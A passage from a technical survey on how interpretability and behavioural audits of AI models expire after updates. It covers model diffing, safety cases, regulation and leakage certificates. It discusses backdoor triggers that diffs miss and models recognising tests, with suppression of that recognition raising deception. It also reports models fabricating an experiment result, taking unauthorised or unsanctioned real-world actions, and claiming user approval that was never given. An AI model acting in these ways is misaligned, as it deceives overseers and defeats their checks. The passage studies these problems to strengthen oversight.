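A feature with an extreme relative length shows only that the crosscoder used it more for one model than for the other, and with an L1 penalty even that difference may be an artifact. If adding the feature to B produces a behaviour and removing it suppresses the behaviour, the auditor has good evidence that B can use this direction. To claim that the update created the direction, the auditor also has to test it in A. The direction for false baking advice, for example, also worked in A.

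Mishra-Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their features match known differences in behaviour, but they have not established that the features reflect differences in how the models compute rather than only in how they represent the same information. If fine-tuning rotated a refusal direction and every later layer adjusted to match, a diff could show a change even though the mechanism stayed the same.

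A confirmed finding still gives the auditor a reason to retest every audit claim that involves the same behaviour, and a candidate to test. In the running example, a new refusal feature in checkpoint B would not refute the claim that refusal depends on $r$. The auditor would remove $r$ from B again and check whether the new feature keeps the model refusing.

### What an empty diff leaves open

A diff that finds nothing important is not enough reason to treat the whole audit as still valid, because the experiments show that diffing methods can miss changes. Mixed training data can hide a change from ADL, and a standard crosscoder can miss a narrow change. Even with the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, much of the difference in behaviour remained in the reconstruction error, which the crosscoder's features do not describe.

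Most of these methods also examine a single layer, usually the middle one. Suppose an update replaces the three heads that write $r$ with three others that write the same direction. The activations at the next layers would look the same and the diff would be empty, but the claim about the heads would be false. The diff could also miss a change that takes effect only in later layers.

What a diff finds also depends on the text used. A backdoor may not change the activations until its trigger appears, and general text may never include the trigger. Activation differences do reveal narrow fine-tuning even on unrelated text, but they depend on uniform training data, which a careful attacker would avoid.

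### Estimating how often a diff misses

Measuring how often a method misses changes requires running it on models whose changes are already known. Ten successes in ten such tests put the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate at about 26%, because a method that misses 26% of changes would still find ten in a row about 5% of the time ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$). This bound assumes that the ten cases are independent, but six of the ten test models had the same kind of problem, so the real uncertainty is larger.

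The test models also need to resemble the update under review. All of these success rates come from narrow fine-tuning, which leaves unusually strong traces, and Szablewski and colleagues showed that the way researchers plant a behaviour affects how easily tools can find it. A developer could build a more relevant test by adding a known, harmless change to the data for its own update, training a copy, and checking whether the diff finds that change. If the diff misses it, finding no other changes is little evidence that there are none.

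### What a diff costs

Kassem and colleagues trained each crosscoder on about 200 million tokens, and Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million aligned pairs. Both models have to process this text, and each new pair of models needs a new crosscoder. Lindsey and colleagues account for the training compute of crosscoders that span several layers. By the same accounting, a crosscoder that spans two models takes about as much compute to train as a separate dictionary of the same size for each model.

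A crosscoder saves work after it has been trained, when people or other models interpret its features. In Claude 3 Sonnet, about 1% of the million features were specific to one model, and a few thousand shared features had directions that no longer matched. Interpreting 1% of the features is much easier than interpreting all of them, but each serious candidate still needs causal tests in both models.

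### Errors from the first audit

A diff covers only what changed, so a conclusion about checkpoint B also depends on the audit of checkpoint A. Suppose A already contained a secret phrase that switches off refusal, and the first audit missed it. If the update doesn't change this trigger, even a perfect diff will class its features as shared, along with hundreds of thousands of others that nobody plans to read. The auditor would then miss the trigger again when certifying B, and could keep missing it in every later version.

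Small changes can also add up over several updates. If each update rotates the refusal direction by 5 degrees the same way, each diff looks minor, but after eight updates the direction has moved 40 degrees, enough to stop the monitor in the earlier example from firing. Developers should therefore keep the last fully audited checkpoint and compare each new version with both that checkpoint and the version immediately before it.

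## Records from deployed models: what developers re-examine and how audits expire

Most studies of updates use small open models that researchers can retrain and inspect. Developers of commercial models publish much less, but their records cover real updates to widely used products. The main record is the system card, which a developer releases with a model to describe its testing. Several of Anthropic's cards since September 2025 include analyses of model internals and identify which checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, the researchers examined, though other developers may work differently.

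Outside customers usually see only a model's name and its answers. The evidence about how their audits expire comes from behavioural tests. One researcher found that test results changed within a year even for a model that had kept its name.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 early and late in post-training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what the company believed to be the first white-box audit of a frontier language model, meaning an audit that examines the model's internals. For the model-diffing part of the audit, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot and checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. They then used it to compare an early post-training snapshot with the final model.

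They give no figures for this check, but it is useful evidence because it comes from the post-training of a large commercial model, whereas Galichin and colleagues tested transfer only in models of up to 9 billion parameters. However, their refusal experiment showed that good reconstruction does not guarantee that the same features still matter.

The team measured each feature's average activation per token on several sets of prompts and ranked the features by how much that average had increased. Four of the sets were honeypots, scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior. Features related to fake or artificial content ranked in the top ten on all four. A dash in the table means the feature was outside the top ten.

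| Feature | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1st | 5th | 1st | 3rd |
| Machine-generated text | 9th | 1st | 8th | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2nd | – | 9th |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7th | – | – |

For the synthetic honeypots, the team measured activations only on the prompts, so the increase could not have come from the model writing that it suspected a test. Activations on ordinary pretraining documents hardly changed, which suggests the increase was specific to certain kinds of text. But Anthropic had used very similar synthetic scenarios in training, so the final model may have learned to recognise that kind of scenario.

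The team also compared the models' outputs, amplifying the differences with the formula that Brzozowski and colleagues later applied to narrow fine-tuning. The amplified model wrote more often, and earlier in its answers, that a scenario looked like a test. In one example, a series of emails gave the model a chance to alter or delete files in its own interest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 analysed the situation as if it were real, while the amplified version wrote that someone seemed to have designed the scenario to pressure it.

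Anthropic concluded that the model could probably recognise tests near the start of post-training and that training made this recognition more prominent, which would be a case of repurposing. However, a frozen dictionary cannot represent new features, so it favours this interpretation. The same limitation weakens the finding that no features for deception or secrecy stood out among the changes. The researchers describe these experiments as far from airtight. Like any diff, the comparison would also have missed a harmful tendency that was equally strong in both snapshots.

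### Suppressing the recognition of tests

If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, its scores may overstate how well it behaves in real use. To investigate this, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations away from representations of being evaluated. This made some kinds of misbehaviour more common, especially cooperating with misuse and going along with leading scenarios. The effect depended on the scenario and the direction suppressed. Even in the worst case, the model showed no more misalignment than Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained some, but not all, of the improvement over those models.

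The same problem affects comparisons between two snapshots. Suppose a model misbehaves on 10% of honeypots early in post-training and on 4% at the end. When researchers suppress the final version's recognition of tests, it misbehaves on 7%. Half of the apparent improvement might then depend on recognising the test, if the suppression has no other effects. Researchers who compared only the model's behaviour would count all six percentage points as improvement.

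Suppressing evaluation awareness also had different effects in different models. *Evaluation Awareness*, an independent summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the internal analysis in the card's white-box section put the rate of evaluation awareness at about 29%. Suppressing it made the model more cooperative with misuse but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that in this later model, suppression increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic had not fully resolved this finding when it released Opus 4.7.

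An auditor who assumed that the Mythos Preview result also applied to Opus 4.7 would have underestimated the effect on deception. Both accounts are second-hand, and they compare different models instead of successive versions of one. They are still a reason to repeat such experiments on each new model.

### An early snapshot in place of the released model

The white-box evidence for Claude Mythos 5.1 comes from a version that Anthropic did not release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, reports evaluations of the final snapshot unless it specifies otherwise. In the white-box section, however, all activations came from an early snapshot, and Anthropic reports no repeat on the final weights in that section.

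The team used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that turns an internal activation into a written description. An investigator built on Claude applied it to transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning, and looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote or did. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

In one transcript, the model had written two strategies for a browser game's computer opponent and reported that one won decisively in its test runs, although it had no tools for running code. The NLA's descriptions at the words reporting this result indicated that the model was inventing the experiment. In another transcript, the model handled a long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user well. The NLA described the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody in it had mentioned grading. In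 other groups of cases, the model took an unauthorised action after concluding that the environment was fake, or internally represented the user as having approved something they had not.

Anthropic judged these findings consistent with those from earlier models and saw no sign of significant misalignment. That conclusion applies to the released model only if later training did not make the relevant mechanisms worse or add new ones. Because the investigator examined flagged transcripts, the findings don't show how common these behaviours were, even in the early snapshot.

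An NLA can go out of date, just as a probe can, and Anthropic does not specify which snapshot it trained this one on. Researchers could partly repeat the analysis with little work by running the final model on the same transcripts and checking whether the NLA produced similar descriptions at the same words. If so, the old findings would probably still apply. Otherwise, they would need to find out whether the model had changed or the NLA no longer described it accurately.

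The behavioural and internal evidence in one card can therefore describe different versions of a model. Anthropic ran the honesty tests for Mythos 5.1 on the final snapshot, for example. Combining results from several snapshots can also understate how often the final model shows a behaviour. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes a description of a check for deliberate underperformance that drew 1,000 transcripts from a mixture of versions, including two partly trained snapshots and the final one. If 250 came from the final model, a behaviour that occurred in 4% of those 250 and none of the others would appear in 1% of the total. Reporting results separately for each snapshot would avoid this.

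Researchers may use early snapshots because of time pressure, since these let them start building and applying their tools before training ends. longform.social reports that Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to review a draft of the alignment section for Opus 4.7. According to the review, Anthropic had assembled the assessment under time pressure, and the company broadly agreed.

### One set of weights in two products

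Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, so a finding about one model's internals also applies to the other. The products can still behave differently, because an older model can answer when a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1. In the configuration Anthropic tested, the older model was Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology and AI research. These substitutions made the system slightly less aligned on several measures. An audit of Fable 5.1's internals would not cover those answers, so an auditor of the whole product would also have to examine the older models.

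The same distinction applies to the versions released in November, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as one underlying model with different safeguards.

### Evaluation awareness in the newest models

By November 2026, Anthropic was comparing evaluation awareness across several models. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge model then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes these figures from the card for Mythos 5.2:

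| Model | Released | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | 43% |

The figures are comparable only if the tools work equally well on all four models. They apply to the deployed products only if the activations came from the released weights. The cut-off at 6 can also exaggerate a small general shift in scores.

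cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The increase to 43% suggests that recognising a test influenced more of the model's choices, but not whether those choices would have been worse in real use. The suppression experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 addressed that question more directly.

The card for Mythos 5.2 also has a section on goal guarding, according to the contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Goal guarding is when a model acts to protect its goals from training. If a model did this, an auditor would have less reason to assume that later training had removed a problem found in an early snapshot.

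### Conclusions that depend on earlier models

Developers also reuse conclusions about one model when they assess the next. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared that model with Claude Fable 5, which the company had rated as posing very low alignment risk. It judged Opus 5 to be no more capable overall and found no new concerning alignment properties. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the overall rating from the company's August *Risk Report* (2026). One of that report's claims is that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the models it covers, and another relies on direct assessment.

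Experience with similar models is relevant evidence, but relying on it means that an error about one model can affect the ratings of later ones. On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a report on Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. By September, Anthropic rated alignment risk as "low" instead of "very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. In October, the company published its own re-examination, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

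In this case, new evidence changed the conclusion even though the model had not been trained further. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of one model with different safeguards, so the incident was also relevant to the rating that Anthropic had used as a reference point for Opus 5. A developer that reuses conclusions in this way needs a record of which later assessments depend on each earlier one.

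### No control group and selective disclosure

System cards show what developers do, and they cover training runs that few outside researchers could reproduce, but the comparisons they report are not controlled experiments. Comparing an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the final model can show that features for fake content became more active, but not which part of post-training caused the change. Identifying the cause would require training a second model without, for example, the scenarios that resembled honeypots.

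Developers also choose which snapshots, prompts and examples to publish. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described ten groups of behaviour that it found interesting and illustrated two of them. Readers can't tell how many other groups there were or how often each behaviour occurred. If a card doesn't mention repeating an audit on the final weights, the company may have done so without reporting it, but readers are left without evidence about the released model.

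### The same behavioural audit a year later

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how long an audit of a model's behaviour, rather than its internals, remains accurate when a provider controls the model. Each model acted as a venture capital investor. It read a startup pitch and a founder profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The study kept the pitch the same within each comparison and varied the founder's name and university to signal gender, origin and education.

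There were 216 founder profiles, and Facchini submitted each one 25 times, so testing one model on one pitch took 5,400 calls. The three rounds added up to 248,400 calls over 13 months:

| Date | Models | Pitches per model | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | 4 | 1 | 21,600 |
| 14 September 2026 | 6 | 1 | 32,400 |
| 18–19 October 2026 | 6 | 6 | 194,400 |

Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the hosting service Facchini had used no longer offered the DeepSeek model on the same terms.

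Founders from elite universities (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) received more money than founders from less prestigious ones in all 16 runs of the main comparison. In the final round, this premium was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and one model accounted for all three exceptions. The successor models favoured the same founders, but by different amounts. In GPT-4.1, the premium fell to about four fifths of its original size, and the overall pattern of the nine effects that Facchini measured was significantly different. In one successor, the preference had a larger effect on whether the model invested than on how much it offered.

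The original audit was therefore still right about the direction of the bias, but not its size. The size matters when a rule sets a limit. If the limit were a premium of 0.45 standard deviations, a model with a premium of 0.50 would fail, but it would pass if the premium fell to four fifths of that, or 0.40. If the premium rose instead, an old pass could become invalid.

### Version drift and product drift

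Facchini distinguishes two ways such an audit can expire. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model under the same name but changes how it runs, for example by altering the infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or withdraws the model.

Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October. An audit of the older model could have become outdated after eight weeks, even though customers were still requesting the model by the same name.

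The evidence for version drift is weaker. The 2025 and 2026 prompts were identical byte for byte, so they cannot explain why GPT-4.1 changed. But in 2025 Facchini did not record the model name that the server returned with each answer, so the earlier model has to be identified from the code that made the requests. Facchini therefore treats version drift as an interpretation, not an established cause.

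Facchini developed the theory and hypotheses about expiry after collecting the first two rounds of data, so these rounds show only that the results are consistent with the theory. The two OpenAI models ran on the same day, but for the other three providers the old model ran in 2025 and its successor in 2026, so the effect of the new model can't be separated from that of the year between them.

Facchini also examined the documentation, policies and contracts of six firms. The firms promised between zero and six months' notice before changing or retiring a model, and in both cases that Facchini could check, the provider gave less notice than it had promised. An annual audit could therefore become outdated long before its renewal date.

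### Applying the findings to internal audits

Facchini argues that a property can hold for a whole class of models even when the evidence for it covers only one of them. Claims about internals may similarly differ in how widely they apply. The claim that some direction controls refusal may well hold for the next version, since Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in every chat model they studied, but a claim about three particular heads applies to a single checkpoint. The investment experiment measured only behaviour, so it does not test this.

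Version drift can affect an internal audit differently from a behavioural one. If a provider adds a safety filter outside the model, customers may see more refusals, but every claim about the model's internals remains true. If the provider quantizes the weights, the answers may look the same even though the internal evidence has expired. Customers cannot tell from the answers alone which change was made. They also cannot check the weights against a cryptographic hash, the method *BlockCert* proposes, because they never receive the weights.

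Facchini recommends that every response identify the model version that produced it. To be useful for an internal audit, this identifier would have to change whenever the weights or their numerical precision changed, and the audit report would have to name the exact snapshot the researchers examined. Readers of the Mythos 5.1 card could then check whether the model answering them was the one whose activations Anthropic studied.

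## What re-audit schedule a safety case needs

Few developers could find the resources to repeat every audit after every update, so they have to decide which claims to retest, how thoroughly, and when. These decisions depend on how they use the audit. In a safety case, a finding about the model's internals supports a particular step of an argument, and the finding needs retesting when an update could invalidate that step.

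### Where an audit enters the argument

Most safety cases for AI consist of claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies of such cases. They class interpretability findings as mechanistic evidence, which mainly supports arguments about what causes a hazard or what a model cannot do. Six of the studies explicitly used mechanistic evidence, while about 40 used behavioural tests.

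Suppose a developer wants to release checkpoint B of the chat model from the running example, protected by the monitor that the auditor tested on checkpoint A. The argument might run as follows:

1. On A, the monitor caught 97% of the harmful requests in a large test set.
2. The monitor therefore catches at least 95% of harmful requests to A.
3. The update from A to B did not lower the catch rate.
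4. The monitor therefore catches at least 95% of harmful requests to B.
5. With this monitor and human review of its alarms, B is safe enough for public release.

Step 3 is the premise that A and B agree in the relevant respect. What the two checkpoints must have in common depends on the claim:

| Claim in the safety case | What has to be true of B |
|---|---|
| Some direction controls refusal | At least one direction does so, though it need not be the old one |
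| $r$, written by three named heads, controls refusal | The same direction and the same heads still have this causal role |
| No secret phrase switches refusal off | The update added no such trigger |
| The monitor catches 95% | Harmful requests still score above the old threshold |

Safety cases built on behavioural tests need the same premise. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) examines Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind argues that a model would need both exceptional stealth and awareness of its own situation to do so, and that tests show Gemini lacks at least one of them. The model's documentation adds what amounts to step 3 with a time limit. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before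 the next regular test will also stay below the dangerous level.

Barrett and colleagues also object that the tests measure behaviour on particular tasks, whereas the safety claim is that the model lacks dangerous internal capabilities. Internal evidence could in principle narrow that gap, but in April 2025 Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* described interpretability as very far from providing the confidence needed for a safety case based on understanding the model. He and colleagues have since certified some internal claims with known error rates, but only narrow ones in fairly small models. For now, internal evidence is better suited to supporting a safety case than to being its only basis.

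### Safety cases that change with the model

In aviation or nuclear engineering, a safety case usually stays stable until the next design change or certification cycle. AI models change much more often, and the company that deploys a model may not control when. Lee, Zhu and colleagues therefore propose that every safety case list the updates that require revalidating its claims. They also propose connecting the claims to live measurements and keeping each validated version in a registry, so regulators could trace what changed. At most a tenth of the studies they reviewed linked claims to monitoring after deployment.

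*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes "live certification", in which a certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, safety configuration and deployment route. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed the change. Similarly, an aviation organisation must apply to amend its certificate if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. There is no consensus yet on which changes to AI systems count as material.

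Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers ask how long a safety case remains valid and why. They are uneasy about assuming that a model's capabilities will stay low until the next test, because developers are deliberately building some of the abilities that would undermine the safety case. One example is situational awareness, which makes a model more useful. They want each safety case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

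These proposals give little guidance on evidence from model internals. Lee, Zhu and colleagues expect all evidence to be recent and reproducible, but they mention traceability to system versions only for operational data such as logs. Findings about internals need that traceability at least as much. Tying a certificate to the model version would provide it, but the certificate would then lapse completely after any update, whether the update rounded the weights or added a new stage of pretraining. One way to avoid this is to define a material change separately for each claim, as any update that could plausibly make the claim false or its test inaccurate.

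Passing one re-audit does not show that the next update will be harmless. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes this point about world models, which predict how an environment will respond to actions. It recommends testing safety-critical behaviour even after localised changes, and keeping a configuration the operator can roll back to.

### Calendar dates and events in current rules

New York City schedules re-audits by the calendar. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and Facchini notes that the result serves as evidence for up to a year. If a provider replaced the underlying model every eight weeks, the audited model would be in use for only 8 of the 52 weeks between annual audits, or about 15% of the time.

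The EU AI Act relies more on events to trigger reassessment. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's legal duties. From December 2027 at the earliest, the provider must also declare the system's expected accuracy, though the Act does not prescribe how to measure it. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) describes an exemption for systems that continue to learn, under which changes that the provider predetermined in the initial conformity assessment do not require a new one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer specifies modifications in advance.

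The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers to complete its risk management process before major deployment decisions, such as releasing or significantly updating a model, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says the code also calls for lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points during development. Developers also submit a Model Report before release and update it as the risks evolve, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

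Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, requires Risk Reports on the company's models. Its recommendations for the industry allow one analysis to cover a broad category of models, so not every release needs its own. For AI that could automate or greatly accelerate research, the policy's planned measures include alignment assessments that meaningfully incorporate mechanistic interpretability.

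OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When OpenAI updated it, the company promised to publish findings with each frontier release and to use reports on its safeguards in deployment decisions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that the company was preparing another version after an unreleased model reached external systems during a test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied the Preparedness Framework to its new model. Evidence about a model's internals may come from outside assessors, since OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) lists the interpretability company Goodfire among them.

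| Rule or policy | What prompts a new assessment | Evidence involved |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | A year has passed | A bias audit of the hiring tool |
| EU AI Act | A change outside those predetermined at the first assessment | Declared accuracy, with no prescribed way to measure it |
| FDA change control plan | A change outside the plan | Modifications specified in advance |
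| EU code of practice | A release, a significant update or a development trigger | Model evaluations and risk assessment |
| Anthropic's policy | Risk Reports, which may cover several models | Includes mechanistic interpretability |
| OpenAI's framework | A frontier release | Capability findings and safeguards reports |

If audits follow a fixed calendar, outsiders can tell whether one is overdue without knowing about the developer's updates. Scheduled audits also catch problems that no update caused. Anthropic raised its risk rating in 2026 after an incident in a cybersecurity test, although nobody had retrained the model. But a false claim can stay in the safety case for months until the next audit.

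Facchini recommends event triggers because they respond sooner, but they depend on developers reporting each update and correctly judging whether it is significant. The size of an update is a poor guide to its significance, since about 200 ordinary training examples were enough to make a Llama model vulnerable to misleading hints in chat format. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests other triggers, including safety incidents and unexpected gains in capability. These triggers would miss an update that replaced a mechanism without changing behaviour. A sound schedule therefore needs a trigger for any change to the weights, one for incidents, and a fixed date as a backstop.

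### Whether an update stays within its declared scope

Exempting predetermined changes from re-audit makes sense only if an update changes the model where the developer intended and nowhere else. Usama and Qadir found that ordinary fine-tuning often doesn't meet this condition, and they developed a way to certify updates that do.

Before training, the developer declares a *change envelope* $E$, the set of inputs on which the update is supposed to change the model's decisions. This could be all medical questions. The developer publishes a cryptographic hash of the definition, so that nobody can redraw the boundary later around whatever happened to change. After training, the auditor runs the old model $f_0$ and the new model $f_1$ on the same inputs and measures the leakage, which is the rate of changed decisions outside the envelope:

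$$\lambda(E) = P\big(f_1(x) \neq f_0(x) \,\big|\, x \notin E\big)$$

Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions are medical, and the update changes 44 decisions on those and 80 on the rest. The leakage is 80/800, or 10%, and only 44 of the 124 changed decisions, or 35%, are within the declared scope. The test compares only the two models' decisions, so it doesn't require an answer key. A limit on changes across all inputs would not work, because a useful update is meant to change some decisions.

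Most of the experiments used a pool of 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven subject areas. Usama and Qadir trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on narrow tasks. One update taught medical questions, another taught legal questions, and a third taught an office rule that files science and technology news under "Business". These are the results for ordinary LoRA training:

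| Model and update | Decisions changed inside scope | Decisions changed outside scope | Share of all changes inside scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, legal | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news rule | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 23.8% | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 35.9% | 15.6% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, news rule | 25.4% | 30.5% | 7.6% |

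Across all the medical, legal and news-rule runs, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were inside the declared scope. Numerical noise cannot explain these changes, because running an unchanged model with a different batch size, which slightly alters rounding, changed less than 1% of decisions in these two models.

Much of the leakage did not show up in accuracy scores. The medical update to Qwen raised accuracy outside medicine by 1.1 percentage points, but 7.7% of answers outside medicine switched between right and wrong. The news rule leaked partly because "Business" was always option C in the training data, so the models learned to choose C more often on unrelated questions. Shuffling the options reduced Qwen's leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%, which is still far above the noise.

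### What predicts leakage, and how to reduce it

Leakage closely tracked how far the update had moved the model's answer probabilities on inputs outside the envelope, measured by KL divergence. Across 256 trained variants, the rank correlation between the two was 0.94. There is also a mathematical reason for the link. If the old model's favourite option leads the runner-up by a probability gap of $g$, the decision can change only if

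$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}}) \ge \frac{g^2}{2}$$

If a model gives one option 70% and the next 20%, the gap $g$ is 0.5, so the divergence must reach at least 0.125 before the model's top choice can change. A much smaller divergence can be enough when the two probabilities are close.

The usual remedies, such as training for less time or penalising large weight changes, either left too much leakage or weakened the intended change. Usama and Qadir had more success with *anchoring*, which adds a penalty for moving away from the old model's answers on a set of unlabelled prompts $\mathcal{A}$:

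$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \beta \cdot \underset{x \in \mathcal{A}}{\text{average}}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{old}}(x) \,\|\, p_{\text{new}}(x)\big)$$

With the penalty strength $\beta$ set to 1, Qwen's leakage fell from 9.9% to 3.3% for the medical update and from 21.8% to 1.6% for the news rule, which the model still learned. Anchored medical, legal and news-rule updates to Qwen and Llama could be certified as leaking less than 5% after 200 to 1,750 samples, while no ordinary LoRA update could be.

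For anchoring to work, the anchor prompts must have the same format as the traffic the developer wants to protect, and full fine-tuning also needs a small learning rate. Most anchored versions of Mistral-7B still failed. On Qwen, anchoring also reduced an already small medical improvement from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2.

An update with a small average effect can still have a large effect on one kind of question. One anchored update to Qwen, trained on deliberately false facts, leaked only 5.3% overall but changed about 90% of decisions on questions about neighbouring facts. A safety case should therefore include a separate certificate for harmful requests. When Usama and Qadir tested 720 unsafe prompts separately, the medical updates changed 1.4% to 2.1% of refusal decisions, compared with 0.3% to 1.0% from numerical noise.

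The method failed on open-ended chat. Tiny numerical differences accumulate over a long answer, so changing only the batch size altered the substance of 21% of Qwen's responses and 11% of Llama's, according to a judge model. Ordinary updates changed 40% to 51% of responses and anchored ones changed 23% to 40%, so none of the updates could be certified at 5% or 10%. These certificates therefore work for decisions, such as choosing an option, but not for the conversations that make up most of a chatbot's work.

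### How many unchanged decisions are enough

The simplest test uses a fixed number of inputs, drawn at random from outside the envelope, and passes only if no decision changes. If the real change rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no changes in $n$ inputs would be $0.95^n$. To keep this chance at or below 5%, the auditor needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

so 59 unchanged decisions bound the change rate at 5% with 95% confidence. A 2% bound takes 149.

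This test needs only 59 samples, but it often fails acceptable updates. An update with a real change rate of 1%, well within the limit, would pass only 55% of the time ($0.99^{59}$). Even the unchanged Qwen model would fail about a third of the time because of its 0.7% numerical noise. A test that allows some changes needs more samples. Usama and Qadir needed a median of 1,070 to certify a 2% limit when the real rate was 1%.

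The auditor must also fix the number of inputs beforehand. In simulations of updates that leaked exactly 2%, an auditor who recalculated an ordinary confidence bound after every five samples and stopped at the first good result wrongly certified 33% of the updates. Tests designed for continuous checking avoid this problem but need somewhat more samples. If no decisions change, one such test needs 172 samples to certify a 2% limit, instead of 149.

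### Certificates over several updates

Each certificate compares a model with the one immediately before it. To bound the total change after $T$ updates, the auditor can add up the individual bounds:

$$P\big(f_T(x) \neq f_0(x),\; x \notin E_1 \cup \dots \cup E_T\big) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the share of all inputs that lie outside envelope $E_t$ and whose decision changed in update $t$. The bound works because if the first and last models disagree on an input, at least one update must have changed the decision. If $\ell_t$ is at most 5% for each update, the total after four updates is at most 20%, but after 20 updates the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

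Comparing the latest model directly with the original gives a tighter bound than adding up the bounds for each update, because some changes overlap or cancel out. After four anchored updates to Qwen, the bounds summed to 12.0%, while the certified bound from a direct comparison was 5.2%. The measured change was 4.3%, compared with 19.0% after four ordinary updates.

Both bounds exclude every input that any of the updates declared. The four envelopes in this experiment covered 18.4%, 11.1%, 8.9% and 2.2% of the questions, or about 41% in total, so the final certificate applied to only about three fifths of the traffic. The auditor also needs new test inputs for each update if earlier results on the same inputs influenced which model the developer released.

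### Why unchanged decisions do not renew a claim about mechanism

Suppose checkpoint B makes the same decisions as A on all 10,000 test requests. This is strong evidence that B behaves like A on such requests, but it does not show that refusal still depends on $r$. B could refuse the same requests through different heads, just as Pythia-160m kept performing the name task after one of its name-mover heads lost that function.

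If an auditor compares only decisions, the information distance for this claim is zero, so more samples would not help. Testing the claim requires an intervention, such as removing $r$ from B. Changed decisions do not refute the claim either, because an update might teach the model to refuse more medical questions while refusal still works through the same direction.

A leakage certificate can still support steps in a safety case that concern only behaviour, and auditors can use a failed one to decide where to look. For example, if a medical update changes many legal answers, it probably also affects the model's internals on non-medical inputs.

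Developers could apply the idea of declaring changes in advance to a model's internals. Before training, they would publish the audit claims they expect to survive, with the test and threshold for each. Usama and Qadir did not try this, but it would stop a developer from deciding after a failed test that the claim had never mattered.

### A worked schedule

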